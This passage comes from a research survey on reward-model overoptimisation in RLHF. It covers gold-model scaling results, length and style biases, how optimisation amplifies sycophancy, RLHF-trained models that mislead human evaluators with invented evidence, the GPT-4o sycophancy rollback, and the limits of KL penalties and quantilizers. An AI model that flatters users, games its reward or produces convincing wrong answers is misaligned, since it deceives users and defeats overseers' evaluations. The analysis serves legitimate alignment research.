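K/t + tσ²/2

This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). So even with a perfect reward model, the gain is at most proportional to d, which helps to explain why the measured curves look tidy when plotted against d.

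The number of comparisons sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. The best of 2M draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is on average no more than σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean. The possible gain is therefore roughly proportional to the square root of K, the KL divergence from the starting model, or of log M, whichever is smaller. Once K is larger than about log M, the comparisons provide no more information to guide further movement away from the starting model.

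The results matched this prediction closely. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment doesn't quite settle which of the two logarithmic formulas is right, but returns diminish sharply under both. If the peak gain is proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only a quarter.

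The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues added realistic noise that reversed about a third of the labels, and when they reweighted sampled answers with the exponential formula instead of using best-of-n. But they trained no policies, and their largest n corresponds to a KL of only 8 nats. For the reward models trained on the most data, the true peak may be at a higher KL.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing. Their reward models, or judges, were language models that read two stories and picked the better one. They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters using votes on Reddit stories, then trained smaller judges on its choices. The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and were trained on a judge's preferences between pairs of their own new stories.

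With some judges, the gold ratings rose and then fell, much as in 2022. One 4-billion-parameter policy, trained with a judge that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, reached an Elo rating of 803 from the gold judge, then dropped to 501 by the end of the run. Larger policies peaked sooner with judges of this kind. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion one at about step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best at the end, around step 460. With a judge that gave its verdict directly, the 8-billion-parameter policy was still close to its best at the end.

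This seems to contradict the earlier finding that policy size hardly matters. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the earlier finding rests on two policy sizes, so it was always tentative. But both results may be right, because Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same KL, whereas Raychev and colleagues compared them at the same training step. A larger policy that learned faster could peak at an earlier step without peaking at a smaller KL. The number of steps still matters to a developer deciding when to stop a run, and the newer result is a reason not to reuse a stopping point that worked for a smaller model.

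### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model makes it easy to measure the gap between a proxy and the labels it learned from, but it can't be used to measure the gap between those labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. For example, the best of 30,000 answers to their riddle was about a pothole, "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity", and the gold model scored it 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge answer. By the experiment's definition, optimisation had found a better answer, though most people would say the sponge was right.

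The gold model also resembles the proxies more than a person would. In the 2022 experiment, all the reward models used the GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues point out that reward models' errors tend to be correlated. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate the same kind of answer, the policy can exploit that error while its gold score keeps rising. In that respect, the synthetic curves probably make reward models look more robust than they are.

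A gold model can also underrate answers, so some of the measured fall could be an error in the gold score rather than a loss of quality. Like the proxy, it learned from a limited range of answers, and heavy optimisation takes the policy outside that range. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human stories, but they say this doesn't establish that it is reliable on stories from a heavily optimised policy. In one of their most successful settings, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line. A person who read twenty of these stories would notice the repetition, but a judge that compares two at a time can't detect it.

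Human ratings are much rarer in the recent work. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used existing collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had each rated. They treated one rater, or GPT-4o, as the proxy and the other raters' average as the true quality. From 30% of the items, they predicted how average quality would change if someone gave more weight to high-scoring items among the other 70%. Their formula is

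gain = A√KL + B × KL

which has the same form as the best-of-n law, with B in place of −b. A depends on how well the proxy and the human ratings agree, and B on how that agreement changes towards the top of the proxy's range. The predictions were more accurate than those that used A alone, so a modest set of repeated ratings can give some warning that returns will diminish.

Choi and colleagues tested the formula only up to a KL of 0.10. Even choosing the better of two answers has a KL of 0.19, so their results cover only the beginning of the curve. When they trained a model with DPO, the gain, as measured by another reward model rather than by people, was about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same KL.

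Lambert describes a cheaper check that developers can run during training. They split the comparisons in half, train a reward model on each half, and optimise the policy against only one of the models. If that model's score keeps rising after the other's stops, the policy is exploiting errors specific to the first model. This check can detect errors caused by limited data, but not mistakes that the labellers made consistently, because both models will share them.

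Researchers would have to repeat the 2020 experiment with human raters on a current policy and reward model to settle how far current reward models can be optimised before quality falls. They would train well past the usual stopping point, save the policy at regular intervals, and have people compare each saved version's answers with the starting model's in a blind test. The raters should not be the people whose choices trained the reward model. They would also need enough time and expertise to check the answers, or the experiment would measure only what looks good to a hurried reader. Several runs with policies of different sizes would show whether larger policies reach peak quality at a lower KL divergence as well as in fewer steps.

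This would be expensive but feasible. A thousand comparisons per saved version are enough to distinguish a 60% win rate from a 55% one with reasonable confidence, so ten versions would take about 10,000 comparisons, far fewer than InstructGPT's labelers made. If people's preference for the policy were still rising at the distance where developers normally stop, overoptimisation would be a minor concern for that reward model on those prompts. If that preference had already begun to fall, the developers would be making their models worse while their own scores improved.

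## Which errors of judges and reward models training amplifies

A blind test with human raters can show whether people like a policy's answers, but not whether the answers are right. A reward model may give a bad answer a high score because it predicts its raters poorly, or because it predicts them well and they were mistaken. More comparisons reduce only the first kind of error. Suppose that raters choose a confident wrong answer over a correct one 60% of the time. A developer could estimate this rate to within about 5 percentage points from 100 comparisons, and to within about half a point from 10,000, but the extra labels would only make the reward model prefer the wrong answer more reliably.

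Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this reasoning to raters under strain. If strain affects each rater independently and in no consistent direction, its effects average out. But if distressing work makes most raters favour answers that offer instant reassurance, buying more labels won't remove the effect. Checking whether raters agree won't reveal it, because most of them share the bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit but report no results, so this bias is still a hypothesis.

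Developers can often tell the two errors apart by showing raters the answers that the reward model overrates. If raters reject them, the reward model has mispredicted their preferences, and adding those comparisons to its training data should help. If raters choose them too, only someone with more time or knowledge can correct the score.

### Length, formatting and tone

Length is the easiest bias to measure, for example by the rank correlation between an answer's length and its score, which is 1 if longer answers always score higher and 0 if there is no consistent relationship. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations on the RewardBench 2 test set of 0.37 for an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Allen Institute for AI and 0.27 for one from Skywork. These correlations don't prove that either reward model is wrong, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user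 needs.

Other tests set style against quality. In the hard setting of the RM-Bench benchmark, the better answer in each pair has the plainer style, so a reward model that relies on style will choose wrongly. JudgeBiasBench has separate sets of rewritten answers for length, assertiveness, sycophancy and four other surface qualities. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses both benchmarks. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks, bold markers and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", all of which can affect reward models' scores.

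Reward models may have learned some of these preferences correctly from people. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) notes that a bias towards lists, emojis and bold text is common in human annotations as well as in strong preference models. Removing every format-biased example from the training data only partly removed the bias and substantially reduced accuracy on a general test. Formatting and quality probably overlap in the data, since a list is often a good way to answer a question. People also approve flawed answers that are assertive or wordy, according to earlier findings cited in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024).

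Longer answers accounted for part of the benefit of human feedback in Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, and for more of it in another early study. Singhal and colleagues found that training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the imitation-trained model. Either longer answers were better in their settings, or the evaluation was biased towards length, as the reward models were.

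Length can still change which method appears to be best. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers. Its length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if the two answers were equally long. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, report both rates for several ways of training the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

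| Method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 37.9% | 40.3% | 1,837 |
| GPO with a 2-billion-parameter preference model | 48.3% | 37.7% | 2,582 |
| GRPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model | 40.5% | 41.9% | 1,893 |

GPO, a method that repeatedly trains the policy on a preference model's scores, beats DPO by 10 points on the raw measure but loses by almost 3 after controlling for length. The GRPO result shows that reinforcement learning against an ordinary reward model doesn't always produce very long answers. But length control corrects for only one of the judge's biases, and a policy could still raise its score by exploiting another.

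### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimising a reward increases it. Consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A(y) be 1 if answer y endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. At the exponential optimum, answer y's multiplier is w(y) = exp(r(y)/β), so the new rate of agreement is

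(average of A × w) / (average of w)

with both averages taken over the starting model's answers. Subtracting the old rate, which is the average of A, gives

change in agreement = [(average of A × w) − (average of A) × (average of w)] / (average of w)

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of A and w. Agreement therefore rises if the starting model's agreeing answers have larger multipliers, on average, than its other answers.

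Suppose that 30% of the starting model's answers agree with the user, and that these all score 0.2 higher than the rest. With β at 0.2, their multiplier is exp(1), or 2.72 times that of the other answers. The new rate is 0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7), which is 54%. Other penalty weights give these results:

| Penalty weight β | Relative multiplier for agreeing answers | Rate of agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
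| Starting model | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.22 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 2.72 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 7.39 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 96% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.2 means that raters choose the agreeing answer in 55% of the pairs where only one answer agrees. Such a slight preference can therefore produce a model that nearly always agrees.

When optimisation is weak, a model's rate of agreement with false beliefs changes by approximately p(1 − p) × gap / β, where p is the starting rate and the gap is the difference in average score. A model that rarely agrees with false beliefs therefore changes little at first. If it starts at 2%, it reaches only 5% with β at 0.2, but stronger optimisation, with β at 0.05, takes it to 53%.

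Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% score 3. Agreeing answers score much higher on average, so agreement rises from 30% to 49% with β at 1. But with β at 0.2, the few excellent corrections dominate and agreement falls to 0.2%. Similarly, a few very high-scoring agreeing answers could make heavy optimisation increase agreement, even if the reward model favours corrections on average. Best-of-n follows a similar rule, but weights answers by rank instead of score.

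Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still get a lower average score from the reward model. If the reward model can represent raters' preferences exactly, it gives agreeing answers a higher average score if and only if the average log-odds of choosing them over corrections is positive. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but their average log-odds is slightly negative because the tenth loses so heavily, so light optimisation would reduce agreement.

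These results assume unlimited comparison data and a policy that reaches the exact optimum, so the percentages in the table are only illustrative. Shapira and colleagues tested a more useful prediction, the direction of the change.

Researchers added to factual questions either a user's hint, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure", or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that supported the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with three public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The answers that supported the mistake scored higher on average for about 30–40% of prompts, and this proportion was similar for all three reward models.

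They then applied best-of-n to the answers of a different, imitation-trained model. As n grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. A version of the same model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the imitation-trained version. The best-of-n test is good evidence that a score gap measured on one model's answers predicts how selection will affect another's. It is weaker evidence about why the gap exists. The scored answers came from a model instructed either to support the user or to be accurate, so they may have differed in warmth or confidence as well as in agreement. The reward models were also small.

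### How strongly raters favour agreement

The best-known evidence about raters comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The study used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted raters' choices with 71% accuracy, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

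Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 misconceptions, pairing answers that corrected the user with persuasive answers that agreed with the misconception. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time when the correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access tended to choose the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because each agreeing answer was the one that another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 candidates.

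Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, and during it the model became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But best-of-n sampling with the same reward model made another model less likely to repeat users' mistakes or adopt their wrong answers.

A more recent analysis by researchers at Meta finds that raters' preference for agreement is weak and depends on the dataset. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly answers agreed with users' claims, and whether the claims deserved agreement. In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of human labels 92% of the time. They compared the answers that raters chose with the alternatives:

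| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Equal | Chosen answer agreed less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Some of this preference is reasonable, since users are often right. But when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the chosen answer was 23.4 percentage points more likely to be the more agreeable one in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points more likely in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, it was 2.3 points less likely.

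Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes reward models more sycophantic, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to choose answers that agree with it. The large gap in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture but doesn't establish it, since the datasets also differ in topics, models and instructions to raters.

Automated graders can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a language-model grader favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with rubrics that emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, models trained with rubrics that emphasised the values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. Rubrics for randomly chosen values had effects in both directions,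 so a kindly worded rubric doesn't necessarily make a model sycophantic.

### Answers that convince people without being right

A model can also please its raters by making wrong answers harder to detect. Wen and colleagues tested this with about 150 hours of human evaluation. For the reading task, 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice and supporting argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

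The models had 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues first trained them by imitation and then with PPO, using two reward models for reading, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one on people's judgements of similar answers. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote simple tests. The evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely changed:

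| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after PPO | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements on the task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after PPO, so changes in which problems it could solve don't affect the result. On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but its inventions were more convincing after. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. On the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote.

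The reading results have a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the policy saw only the beginning of each story. In about 86–88% of cases, that beginning didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models saw none of the story. Training therefore couldn't teach the policy to choose correct answers, but could still teach it to sound convincing.

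Chandna and colleagues re-ran the version with Chatbot Arena votes, giving both models the full story and using a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering. This time PPO raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they withheld information again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the other reading experiment. They say Wen and colleagues regard the limited information as a deliberate part of the design, since real raters can't check everything.

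The evaluators' mistakes were real, but the reading experiment shows what happens when neither the policy nor the reward model can identify the right answer, so it is poor evidence that RLHF usually misleads people. Developers may still face the same conditions on questions that no available rater can check, where a persuasive answer may well receive a higher reward than a correct one. The programming result has not been similarly corrected, but Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the programming prompts were cut short, and that a limit on the length of the model's programs may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

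### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, shows how this kind of error can get through a company's tests. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

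The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the problem because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

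The covariance result shows how a change in weights alone could have this effect. Suppose agreeing answers score 0.3 lower than corrections on the primary signal but 0.5 higher on user ratings. If user ratings have 10% of the weight, agreeing answers score 0.22 lower overall, and light optimisation reduces agreement. If user ratings have half the weight, agreeing answers score 0.10 higher, and light optimisation increases agreement. OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights or a test that isolates the new signal, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

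OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak safeguard because it measured the same sort of approval that the new signal rewarded. If users like being flattered, a more flattering model will do better in both training and the trial.

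By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release.

### Imitating the answers that raters chose

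Training a model to imitate the answers that raters chose would also pass on their mistakes, but it would amplify them much less. In the earlier example, the starting model agrees with the user 30% of the time, and raters prefer agreement in 55% of mixed pairs. If a developer draws two answers to each prompt, both agree 9% of the time and exactly one agrees 42% of the time. The chosen answer therefore agrees in

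0.09 + 0.42 × 0.55 = 32%

of cases. A perfect imitator of the chosen answers would agree 32% of the time, whereas the RLHF optimum with β at 0.2 agrees 54% of the time. Even if raters always preferred agreement, one round of imitation would only raise the rate to 51%.

Repeating the process removes much of this protection. If the developer collects new comparisons on the imitator's answers and trains on the chosen ones again, agreement rises to 34%, and it reaches 54% after ten rounds. The methods differ largely in how much selection they apply. Repeated selection can also keep raising the average length of answers, whereas one round of imitation can't make answers longer than those in the data.

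Tests on open models give some evidence of how much sycophancy imitation training produces. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. They measured how often each model gave up a correct answer under pressure, how often it agreed with the user's opinions, and how often it was too accommodating when giving personal advice. In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score after imitation training was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

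These results are strong evidence that preference training doesn't cause all sycophancy, but they don't show how much optimising a reward model adds. The preference stage used DPO or a similar method on fixed comparisons, not PPO against a learned reward. Much of the imitation data also came from models that had already been through preference training. For OLMo 3, the largest increase in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came in the reinforcement learning stage after DPO.

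A controlled experiment would start with a model trained only to imitate human-written demonstrations. Researchers would draw pairs of answers from it and have ordinary raters choose between them under a time limit. They would then train one copy of the model to imitate the chosen answers and another to imitate a random answer from each pair. They would train several more copies with PPO at different penalty weights, using a reward model fitted to the same choices. The copy that imitated random answers would show how much of any change came from further training alone.

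Experts with enough time to check the facts would count how often each model endorsed a false claim, and new raters would judge the same answers under the original time limit. The most useful comparison would be between models that the new raters liked equally well. If the PPO models made more mistakes that raters accepted, optimisation would be adding errors beyond those that come from learning what raters like. If they made the same number, the raters' choices would explain the errors, and switching to imitation would reduce them only if the developer accepted a model that raters liked less.

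To separate raters' mistakes from the reward model's, the researchers would train two more reward models, one on ten times as many hurried comparisons and the other on experts' choices on the original pairs. If the larger set of hurried comparisons removed most of the errors, the original reward model had predicted its raters badly. If only the experts' choices helped, the developer would need better judges.

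## Whether staying close to the starting model limits the damage

Better judges would reduce a reward model's errors. The other common defence is to try to keep the policy too close to the starting model to exploit the errors that remain. If the starting model imitates people, a policy held near it should keep most of the safety of imitation while gaining something from the reward. Developers usually measure closeness by KL divergence, an average over the policy's answers, so a policy can stay close on average and still do something terrible once in every hundred answers.

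### What a KL limit allows

Suppose the starting model behaves harmfully with probability p, and training raises this to P. The smallest KL divergence that allows the change is

KL = P × log(P/p) + (1 − P) × log((1 − P)/(1 − p))

The policy reaches this minimum by multiplying the probability of every harmful answer by one factor and that of every other answer by another.

| Starting probability | KL needed to reach 1% (nats) | KL needed to reach 50% (nats) |
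| --- | --- | --- |
| One in a thousand | 0.01 | 2.8 |
| One in a million | 0.08 | 6.2 |
| One in a billion | 0.15 | 9.7 |
| One in a trillion | 0.22 | 13.1 |

Raising a behaviour from one in a million answers to one in a hundred requires a KL divergence of only about 0.08 nats from the starting model. A model that answers a million prompts a day would go from one such answer a day to ten thousand. Choosing the better of two answers produces a divergence of 0.19 nats, so a limit that allows even this mild selection would also let a one-in-a-million behaviour reach about 2% of answers.

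The KL divergence from the starting model is small because only one answer in a hundred is harmful, although each harmful answer contributes a large amount, log(10,000) or 9.2 nats. The logarithm also grows slowly, so if the behaviour had started out a million times rarer, bringing it up to 1% would produce less than three times as much divergence.

A KL limit makes it hard for rare harmful outputs to become common, and it rules out any text to which the starting model gives zero probability. But a language model gives nearly every possible text a nonzero probability, so the limit rules out very little entirely.

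Training will make harmful answers more likely only if the reward model scores them more highly than other answers, but the advantage need not be large. At the KL penalty weight of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, the optimal policy would raise an answer's probability from one in a million to 1% if that answer scored 0.37 points higher than the alternatives.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting how much more likely each action can become than it would be if a person were choosing. Taylor's method, called a quantilizer, ranks the person's possible actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to how likely the person was to take it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea, which Taylor presented at a workshop in 2016.

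Let D(a) be the probability that an imitator takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer discards 99% of the probability and makes each action it keeps 100 times as likely. In general, Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. If C(a) is the harm that action a does, and harm is never negative, then

(sum over actions a) Q(a) × C(a) ≤ (1/q) × (sum over actions a) D(a) × C(a)

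Expected harm therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/q. If the imitator causes a catastrophe once in a million actions, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% (q = 0.01) causes one at most once in ten thousand actions. Its KL divergence from the imitator is log(1/q), or 4.6 nats. A policy constrained only by a KL limit of 4.6 nats could cause the same catastrophe 38% of the time.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because drawing n answers can't make any answer more than n times as likely. PPO with a KL penalty doesn't cap how much more likely an answer can become. Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer.

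The guarantee assumes that the imitator is safe. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* states this as a limit on average harm under the reference distribution, where harm is unknown but never negative. If one in a thousand of the imitator's actions does serious harm, as many as one in ten of its top 1% could. The bound also treats the harm of each action as fixed. Selling a share is harmless when one trader does it, but might not be if every copy of a model does it at once.

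A quantilizer's guarantee weakens when it makes repeated decisions. If it picks from the top tenth at each of six steps, it can make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely as under the starting model. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A developer would therefore have to rank whole answers or whole plans instead of single tokens. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for something similar in environments with finitely many states.

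Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studied what happens when the score can also miss benefits. Suppose half of a person's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden cost of 1,000. The person does no harm on average, but a quantilizer might select only the costly half. Carey proved that quantilizers give the best guarantee when the hidden part of the reward has an upper limit. If it has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

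Carey also tested the method on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game. Agents trained to maximise the proxy did badly at all three. For example, a simulated hopping robot that earned reward for leaning forward fell over. The quantilizers beat these agents, but one clearly beat imitation only on the hopping task. In the other two environments they did somewhat worse than imitation, including in pinball, the only one for which the theory gave a guarantee. The quantilizers had learned from a limited number of recordings, so they only approximated the policies in the theorems.

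*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing a language model takes a lot of compute but adds little optimisation, and that a developer would probably get more from a bigger model trained for longer. Picking from the top 1% takes roughly a hundred samples per answer, which is practical for an important decision but not for ordinary chat.

### When the reward model's errors have heavy tails

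Limiting harm doesn't guarantee any benefit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when optimising a flawed reward under a KL penalty improves true quality. It treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and the answer depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than exp(−sx) for every positive s. Wealth is heavy-tailed, since a few people have thousands of times the average, while height is light-tailed, since nobody is even twice as tall as average.

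Suppose the starting model's answers score above t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. If a new policy raises the probability of a score above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, the average score rises by at least 10 points, but the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.02 nats. If the policy instead produces scores above a million, it needs them only once in 100,000 answers for the same gain, and the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. A policy can therefore reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

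If the probability were exp(−t), a light tail, the same moves would require about 10 nats at either threshold. Higher scores would become rare so fast that aiming for them would not reduce that number.

When the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can behave almost exactly like the starting model, apart from a few answers whose enormous scores come from error. If true quality is light-tailed, average true quality stays about where it started, however high the proxy reward goes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them, and they expect the outcome to depend on the details of training.

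The problem also arises without KL. They considered keeping only answers that score above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the surviving answers returns to the starting average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer that samples from a very small top fraction q would therefore take on extra risk for almost no benefit.

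Optimisation helps when the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, average true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens, if quality itself has no upper limit.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but its scores for mediocre answers have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. Hardly any answers are good enough to deserve a score above 5, so nearly all the answers that score above 5 are mediocre ones with lucky errors, and their share grows as the threshold rises.

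Kwa and colleagues think this general kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall even though public reward models appear light-tailed. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping, which fits the idea that the penalty slows the damage without correcting the score.

### Measurements on two reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two public reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. The smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens were also roughly normal, but it was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings were light-tailed.

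Sampling reveals little about events rarer than one in 16,000, so the researchers also looked for text that Starling overrated, using a search method designed for attacking language models. The highest-scoring text it found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Doing so would raise the average score by less than 0.03 points, far less than ordinary selection could achieve with the same KL.

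This is fairly good evidence that a few bizarre strings won't easily defeat the penalty on that reward model. It is weaker evidence about fluent but wrong answers, because an attack that swaps individual tokens tends to find gibberish. Nobody rated the texts for true quality, so the measurements cover the reward models' scores but not their errors. The reward models are also small by current standards, and a reward from another source, such as a trading agent's profits, could easily be heavy-tailed.

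A developer can remove heavy tails by capping the reward. This often works well for Atari games, where researchers clip changes in score to between −1 and 1. But a trading agent with capped rewards would have no more reason to avoid a loss far beyond the cap than a loss at the cap.

### Staying close to an imitator instead of a person

Whether the KL penalty limits the damage also depends on how well the starting model imitates people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell point out that a policy can be close to an imitator without being close to the person it imitates. Imitation training barely penalises a model for occasionally making a mistake that the person would never make. A policy identical to such an imitator has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the person.

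They argue that such mistakes are unavoidable in new situations, because a sensible imitator can't be sure what the person would do. Their proof uses an idealised imitator that considers every possible program for predicting the person and halves a program's prior probability for each extra bit of length.

Take any program that fits the person's behaviour so far. Now modify it so that it behaves in the same way until some event that has never happened, such as the clock reaching a new year, and then does whatever earns the most reward. Both programs have made identical predictions, so no past data can favour one over the other. If the modification adds Δ bits, the modified program keeps at least 1/2^Δ of the original's probability. When the event occurs, the imitator must give reward-maximising behaviour about that much probability. A policy can then switch to that behaviour at a total cost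 of about

Δ × log 2 nats

and continue for as long as it likes.

More training data hardly helps. The proof shows that, as data accumulates, simple events that have never happened before run out extraordinarily slowly. Cohen and his co-authors compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem is less alarming for short conversations than for agents that run for a long time. The modification has to include code that searches for the best action. Even a hundred characters of code come to 800 bits, or about 555 nats, far more than a developer would normally allow for one answer. But an allowance of 0.1 nats per action adds up to that much over about 5,500 actions. Real networks also don't consider every possible program, so the theorem doesn't establish how much probability an actual imitator gives to such behaviour.

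### The silent teacher

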